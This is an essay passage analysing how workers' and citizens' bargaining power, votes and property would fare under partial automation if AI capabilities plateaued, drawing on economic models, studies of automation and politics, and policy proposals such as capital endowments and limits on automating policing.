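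The habits Leicht has in mind come from shared experience. People accept paying for unemployment benefit because they work too and could lose their own jobs. Partial automation would preserve some of that sympathy. It would preserve more if job losses were spread across occupations and classes than if they fell on one group that everyone else could look down on.

Elections partly sustain themselves. A party that loses can accept the result because it expects another chance, and officials who have always obeyed the winner have little reason to question doing so. Prosperity also seems to help. In research that von Knebel cites, richer democracies were less likely to start sliding toward autocracy. But wealth gave no further protection once a slide had begun, and only about a fifth of the democracies that began to slide avoided a breakdown.

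The vote can also survive while becoming less useful. Acemoglu presents a model in which elites respond to democracy by spending more on informal power, such as lobbying, bribery or intimidation. If elections give citizens the equivalent of 10 extra units of power and there are five elite families, each family buys two more units, and the elite gets its way exactly as often as before. Small elites do best because each member keeps more of what the group wins, which is worrying if AI concentrates wealth in fewer hands. But the result holds only if there is no limit on what elites can buy. If informal power is harder to get under democracy, elections change outcomes again in the model, so rules on bribery and political money can partly replace strikes as a check on elites.

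Property could also protect citizens. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson points out that if people stop earning wages and AI systems don't earn any, all income goes to the owners of capital, who will be human. Even if AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax those wages heavily and give the money to people. Ownership currently gives most citizens little protection, since the richest 10% of American households hold close to 90% of household-owned shares. Wider ownership would help, but Leicht asks what would stop a government from taking assets from people who had no other leverage. Argentina took over roughly $25 billion of private pension savings in 2008, promising state pensions in exchange, even though it was a democracy whose economy depended on human work.

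Davidson mainly objects to the claim that everyone would lose influence. If AI systems do what their owners want, the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies should be able to foresee the danger and agree on how to avoid it. Davidson guesses that such AI leaving every human disempowered is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that doesn't do what people want. This is a good argument against the most sweeping version of gradual disempowerment, but, as Davidson acknowledges, it shouldn't reassure ordinary citizens, who would be disempowered either way.

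Davidson also suggests that because the process is gradual, people can deal with its problems as they appear, with powerful AI to help them. Leicht fears that the signs will come too late for people to act on them. Partial automation supports Davidson's view of the timing, since many people could still withhold their labor when the first rights came under attack. But if AI had stopped improving, they would not have the superhuman advisers Davidson is counting on.

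## What happens to leverage if AI stops improving but keeps spreading

Companies would go on adopting AI for years after it stopped improving. In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and by 1919 they supplied more than half. Many owners first replaced the steam engine with one big motor and changed nothing else. They saved much more once they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit the work. Much of the gain came from the new layout, though motors also improved over those years.

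### What would keep changing

Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, modeled how far a firm would automate a single task. Rearranged slightly, their firm minimizes:

cost = W × (1 − δr) + κ

- W is what the firm would pay people to do the whole task.
- δ is the fraction of the task that AI could do at all.
- r is how much of that fraction the firm hands over to AI.
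- κ is the cost of the AI system, which rises steeply as r approaches 1, because the last few errors are the most expensive to remove.

During a plateau κ can keep falling as computing gets cheaper, and firms will then choose a higher r. Cheaper AI also weakens workers whose employers never buy it. In the earlier wage example, the availability of a machine cut a worker's pay to $50 a day. If the machine's running costs fall by $10 a day, with no change in what it can do, the worker's pay falls to $45. If they fall by $20, pay falls to the $40 the worker could earn elsewhere, and the employer may as well buy the machine.

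Firms can also raise δ without better AI by changing the task. An insurer whose software can't read handwritten claims can stop accepting them. Ports made a similar change when they adopted containers, which cranes could unload even though they couldn't handle loose sacks and barrels as well as dockworkers did. So a job that looks safe because AI can't do it the way people do today may not stay safe for long.

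People's skills would change as well. During a plateau, nobody would know for some time that AI had stopped improving, so students and employers might avoid many occupations they expected AI to take over. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years. Nine years later American hospitals were short of radiologists. Few students seem to have taken his advice, but if they had, the shortage would have been far worse and would have taken about a decade to fix, because training a radiologist takes about that long.

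As with the freeze on junior hiring, the shortage would give more leverage to people who already had the skills, though there would be fewer of them each year. Senior staff also pass on much of their expertise to juniors on the job, and they may have nobody to teach if their firm gives its routine work to AI and hires no juniors.

### Why firms might stop halfway

Li and colleagues argue that firms will often keep people on part of a task permanently, because near-perfect AI costs too much. Suppose a firm would pay people $100,000 a year to do a whole task, and AI could do 80% of it.

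| Part of the AI-suitable work handed over | Yearly cost of the AI | Total cost for one firm | Total cost per firm if ten firms share the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 70% | $20,000 | $64,000 | $46,000 |
| 90% | $30,000 | $58,000 | $31,000 |
| All | $60,000 | $80,000 | $26,000 |

A firm that bears the whole cost itself does best to stop automating at 90%, but if ten firms share the cost, each does best to automate everything AI can do.

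Li and colleagues estimated these costs for computer vision (AI that interprets images) across 420 tasks in the US economy. If every firm had to develop its own systems, AI would take over work that accounts for only 10.8% of the pay for such tasks, and firms would fully automate 2.4%. If one system could serve everyone in the country who did the same task, the figures would be 99.6% and 95.8%.

The paper's main conclusion, that partial automation is often the long-run outcome, therefore depends heavily on firms not sharing AI. Yet most firms now do share it, by renting a general model from one of a few companies. The economy-wide figure is an upper bound because firms' needs differ, but sharing within a single narrow industry already brings the total to 96.7%. Complicated tasks take longer to automate. Even with sharing within an industry, AI would take over nearly all the visual work of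 airport security screeners, but less than half that of zoologists, who may have to distinguish some 250 kinds of animal.

Costs therefore do little to limit automation in the long run. Workers are better protected by the work AI can't do at all, which made up most of the economy in this study. Even with full sharing, computer vision could profitably take over work accounting for less than 4% of American pay. Language models and robots would add a great deal to that share.

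### Rich countries and poor ones

Boix calls it "quasi-automation" if AI replaces everyone except very highly skilled workers, and "full automation" if it replaces them too. Writing in 2021, Boix thought quasi-automation was more likely. He relied on a 2017 study that put transport, office support and factory jobs at the highest risk and jobs that require original ideas at the lowest. That ranking looks doubtful now, because the occupations most exposed to language models employ more graduates than other occupations do. If AI plateaus, the workers still needed might include many plumbers but few lawyers. Boix's reasoning about politics still applies, though, if those workers are a narrow group.

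In rich countries, Boix expects quasi-automation to raise output and set capital owners and skilled workers against everyone else. How bitter the conflict gets depends on whether schools can train enough people for skilled work and whether there are enough skilled jobs for them. Employers who need only a fraction of the workforce may resist paying for everyone's schooling, and people shut out of good jobs may demand cash instead. Under full automation, skilled workers lose out too, and the conflict is between capital owners and everyone else.

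Boix still thinks democracy would probably survive in rich countries. Of 69 democratic breakdowns between 1800 and 2007, half happened in countries with incomes below $2,500 a head, in 1996 dollars, and none in countries above $10,000. Hungary is well above that level, and the research project V-Dem has since reclassified it as an electoral autocracy. The bigger difficulty is that every rich democracy in the data needed most of its people's work, so we can't tell whether wealth or the need for workers protected democracy. Automation would let countries stay rich while needing fewer workers.

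Boix is gloomier about poorer countries. Companies have no reason to put a factory run by robots where wages are low, so they would move production closer to their customers. Middle-income countries would lose export industries, and the poorest might never build any. A strike by garment workers in Bangladesh worries European retailers only as long as their clothes come from Bangladesh. Poorer countries would still need nurses and drivers, so strikes by those workers would keep much of their force, but governments would have less money to meet anyone's demands.

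Cheap machines could lessen this effect. Boix allows that if the cost of capital falls far enough, poor countries could manufacture for themselves even under full automation. A plateau would help, because a country could buy equipment without worrying that it would soon become obsolete. Manufacturing for itself would make the country's people better off, but it wouldn't give workers back any leverage. The continued growth of Philippine call centers suggests that companies aren't yet rushing to bring service work back to their own countries.

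### How far the labor share could fall

Bond and Kremens (2023), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, study an economy that gets ever closer to automating all tasks. They derive a condition that determines whether all national income ends up with the owners of capital. If automation is slow enough, workers keep a share of income above zero, even though the range of tasks they do keeps shrinking.

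The many-task economy behind the stoppage formula gives a rough idea of why. When tasks are hard to substitute for one another, adding machines makes machine work cheaper and human work relatively more expensive. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and once machines do most tasks, labor's share stays the same if the number of human tasks halves each time the amount of machine work per person quadruples. If automation goes faster than that, the share falls.

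If AI stopped improving for long enough, the number of human tasks would eventually stop shrinking, while firms went on adding machines. Suppose labor's share of income had fallen to 40% by then and machine work per person doubled. The share would rise to 57% if the elasticity of substitution were 0.5, but fall to 32% if it were 2. With a low elasticity, workers could regain a good part of what they had lost simply because AI had stopped improving.

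That recovery requires enough human tasks to employ everyone. Otherwise, the surplus workers have to compete with machines at things machines do well, and their pay falls toward the cost of the machine. Plenty of people would then be ready to replace anyone who went on strike from a job that took little training.

Bond and Kremens suggest a tax-funded basic income if capital ends up with everything. This would deal with poverty, but it wouldn't give people anything more to withhold.

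Trammell's essay *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Forethought, 2026) considers the end point of automation, where machines can do everything people can and customers pay for human work only because a human does it. Trammell again points to inventors, whose new products mean this preference should at most slow the fall in labor's share. Similarly, Americans drink far more soda than they did in 1940, but Coca-Cola's original drink has fallen from over half of soda sales to under a fifth. Labor's share might settle below 5%, or it might stay higher only because of a few star entertainers, while ordinary wages shrink as a share of the economy.

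Neither outcome would give most people any leverage, since others can manage without most relational work of this kind. A 5% share would look the same in the national accounts whether it went to singers or to the workers who keep the power on, but the power workers could bring down a government. Trammell's point about inventors applies to them too, though. Farmers found ways to use less land and power companies switched fuels when the old input became expensive. Human engineers would likewise keep looking for ways around expensive technicians, even if AI gave them no further help.

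### Three places AI could stop

If AI takes over much of the work people do at screens and then stops improving, drivers, nurses, electricians and factory workers could still call a general strike. It would be ruinous, because food, electricity and hospital care would still depend on people being there in person. Accountants and programmers would have lost most of their bargaining power over pay. In the US, federal income tax revenue would fall early on, because the best-paid tenth of taxpayers supply around 70% of it and many of them work in offices. Police and soldiers would still be human, although fewer people would read files and watch surveillance cameras.

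Some of the most critical workers also sit at screens. A train dispatcher or grid controller can stop far more than any one driver can. Replacing a few thousand of them with software could reduce citizens' leverage more than the loss of a million clerical jobs. Leverage would also depend heavily on whether former office workers could fill in for strikers. An accountant can learn to drive a truck in weeks. An accountant couldn't safely replace a striking electrician today, but might handle some repairs with an AI system giving instructions through a headset.

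If AI also drove the trucks and ran most of the factories, the workers behind many of the most famous strikes would be gone. Repair technicians, power line crews, builders and medical staff would hold most of the remaining leverage over the economy, but their strikes would generally work more slowly. A truckers' strike can empty shops within days, but if 1% of a driverless fleet breaks down each day, a repair strike takes 40 days to stop a third of the trucks. At 0.1% a day, it stops only 4% in that time. Whether technicians can outlast their employers could therefore depend on how reliable the machines are, as well as on any law that bars strikes in essential services.

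By that stage a great many people would have no work to withhold. They could still vote and protest in large numbers. The government would need human police to break up the protests, and many of those officers would have relatives in the crowd. Most citizens' protection would depend more on the people who enforce the law than on their own jobs.

If AI then took over much of policing and administration, that protection would disappear too. Technicians and nurses could still do enormous harm by stopping work. But a government that needed only a few hundred loyal staff to identify strike organizers and freeze their accounts would find it much easier to force essential workers to do their jobs, as planters in the American South did after taking away Black workers' votes. Police and soldiers make up less than 2% of the American workforce, so this last step would barely show in employment figures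 or the labor share, but it would probably affect citizens' ability to stop a loss of rights more than the other two.

The harm would depend largely on who controls the systems. Fifty police forces that each run their own software and answer to different courts are harder to misuse than a single national system. A rule that a named officer must approve every arrest or account freeze would also help, provided officers could refuse without losing their jobs.

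AI doesn't have to reach these points in that order. Surveillance and paperwork are largely office work, so a government could automate much of its repression while people still drove the trucks and ran the factories, as China's government has begun to do.

### How voters and parties have responded

People who see their leverage slipping could use what is left to demand protection, and in a democracy the obvious first step is to vote. The evidence on how they vote is not very encouraging. *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) studied 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015 and found that people more exposed to robots were more likely to support radical-right parties, even after allowing for other explanations such as nativism and globalization. *We Were The Robots* (2019), an earlier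 paper by the same three economists, found that exposure also made people less satisfied with democracy and less confident that they could influence politics.

Stanig told PsyPost that the decline of unions may help explain why the reaction went to the right. If so, losing unions also affects what workers ask for, since a union might have turned the same anger into demands about machines and pay.

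The evidence on AI itself and workers' politics is mixed. Ranjit Lall, in *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that western Europeans in jobs exposed to AI often expect it to raise their earnings. They are less likely than others to support redistribution, the left or the populist right, and more likely to support the mainstream right. *How does AI automation impact workers' political behaviour?*, which covers 26 European countries, links exposure to AI to support for the radical right. The two papers may differ partly in what they count as exposure, since the second infers it from patents.

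If Lall is right about expectations, office workers may not ask for protection until it is too late to bargain for it, because someone who expects a raise from AI has no reason to strike over it. Fear of AI isn't obviously more useful, though. AlphaGalileo's *Perceiving AI as a ‘job killer’ negatively influences attitudes toward democracy* describes a survey of more than 37,000 people in 38 European countries. In most of those countries, a majority thought AI destroys more jobs than it creates. The researchers link that belief to worse attitudes toward democracy, the system through which worried voters would have to get help.

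Politicians mostly want AI to spread faster. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) used a language model to sort speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026, and checked the results against human coding. Of the responses politicians mentioned to AI's effect on work, 55.2% involved promoting or investing in AI, 21.8% regulating or restricting it, and 20.6% training. Only 2.3% involved compensation for workers, from unemployment insurance to a basic income.

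Radical-right parties joined the mainstream right in favoring AI adoption, despite their support among workers exposed to automation. Only the radical left mainly wanted to restrict AI, and Greens were evenly split. Parties in government favored adoption more than opposition parties did. Even the calls for regulation had relatively little to do with workers' power. Copyright and the protection of creative industries made up 36.1% of these calls, while software that manages workers, platform work and human oversight together made up 13.0%.

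Parties could still change their positions, since speeches aren't laws and AI and work together took up less than 1% of parliamentary time. They may have a reason to, as 60% of American voters in a 2026 poll reported by The New Republic wanted to pause building data centers while their effects were studied. But for now, workers who vote against governing parties because of automation are often voting for parties that would support automating just as fast.

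### What to bargain for, and when

Compensating people could be harder if AI plateaus than if it improves rapidly. Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026) argues that the redistribution needed is surprisingly modest if AI makes the economy grow by 5% or more a year, but very difficult to achieve if growth stays ordinary while labor's share of income collapses. If that share fell from 60% to 40%, the economy would have to grow by half to keep total wages the same. That would take about four years at 10% growth and 20 years at 2%.

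Money might not be enough to placate displaced workers. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the UK, the US, Denmark and India. A fifth of workers said they would keep their job even if offered 120% of their salary to leave it. When they expected AI to harm their industry, workers who valued their job for its purpose, company or status also became more pessimistic about politics than other workers did. That may help explain why welfare payments haven't prevented a backlash against earlier automation. It also suggests that a government couldn't count on a basic income to keep displaced workers quiet, which gives them a little crude leverage.

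Workers who wait will know more about what AI can do, but they will have less to bargain with. Whatever they win, including property, must also outlast their leverage. Boix proposes giving every person some capital at birth and letting them spend only the returns, but thinks this should wait until AI has created a permanently unemployed class. By then, the people who needed the capital most would have very little leverage to demand it. Boix also warns that people with secure jobs may turn against a basic income. The best time to win either policy is probably while most voters still have jobs and can imagine losing them.

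Limits on adoption preserve leverage directly, but they expose firms and countries to competition from those without such limits. A plateau would cap the losses of a country that holds back, which otherwise falls further behind every year as AI improves. If full adoption would raise output by 20%, a country that adopted no AI would end up about 17% poorer than rivals that adopted it fully, and one that protected only a few critical occupations would lose much less.

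Such a limit may do the least economic harm in policing. Human officers are a small part of the workforce, and leaving police decisions to them would not make a country's exports less competitive. Rulers who might want to ignore a court would object, but far fewer businesses would have a reason to back them than if the limit applied to factories. By contrast, militaries compete directly with one another, so a ban on automated weapons would need other countries to agree.

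Elections could bring about some of this without any strikes. Boix argues that democracies tend to correct themselves, because politicians who ignore a serious problem lose office. That works only if politicians answer to voters and the shock isn't too sudden. The richest 0.01% of US households gave 10% to 15% of federal campaign contributions until the early 1990s. In 2012 they gave 40%, about four times as much as unions. If AI moves more income to its owners, voters will have to overcome more of this spending to get problems fixed.

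### Which losses people could reverse

Workers can rebuild an organization if employers still need their work. About one American worker in ten belonged to a union in 1933, and about a third did by 1945, after Congress had protected the right to organize and the war had made labor scarce. Organizers can't do the same for people whose jobs a machine does more cheaply. If AI stops improving, those people have some hope, because new kinds of work could appear that existing AI can't do, and no better AI would arrive to do them.

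Lost skills come back slowly, and only if somebody remembers them. In the 2000s American engineers spent years relearning how to make Fogbank, a material used in nuclear warheads. Production had stopped around 1989, few good records existed, and most of the people who knew the process had left. A hospital or power company that had run on AI for 20 years could be in the same position. Its owners could hardly go back to human staff even if a new government told them to, so a vote to limit AI might come too late to have much effect. Keeping some people trained and in practice would be a fairly cheap precaution, and it would also preserve a group of workers whom the employer might need.

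Control over enforcement is the hardest thing for people to win back once they lose it, because they need the freedom to organize in order to win back anything else. During a plateau, existing surveillance tools would keep getting cheaper for a government that no longer needed many officers. Its opponents would also get cheaper tools, but would have to use them under government surveillance.

The plateau might also end. Researchers could find a new method after ten years without progress, and workers whose jobs had seemed safe would then lose leverage they had never used.
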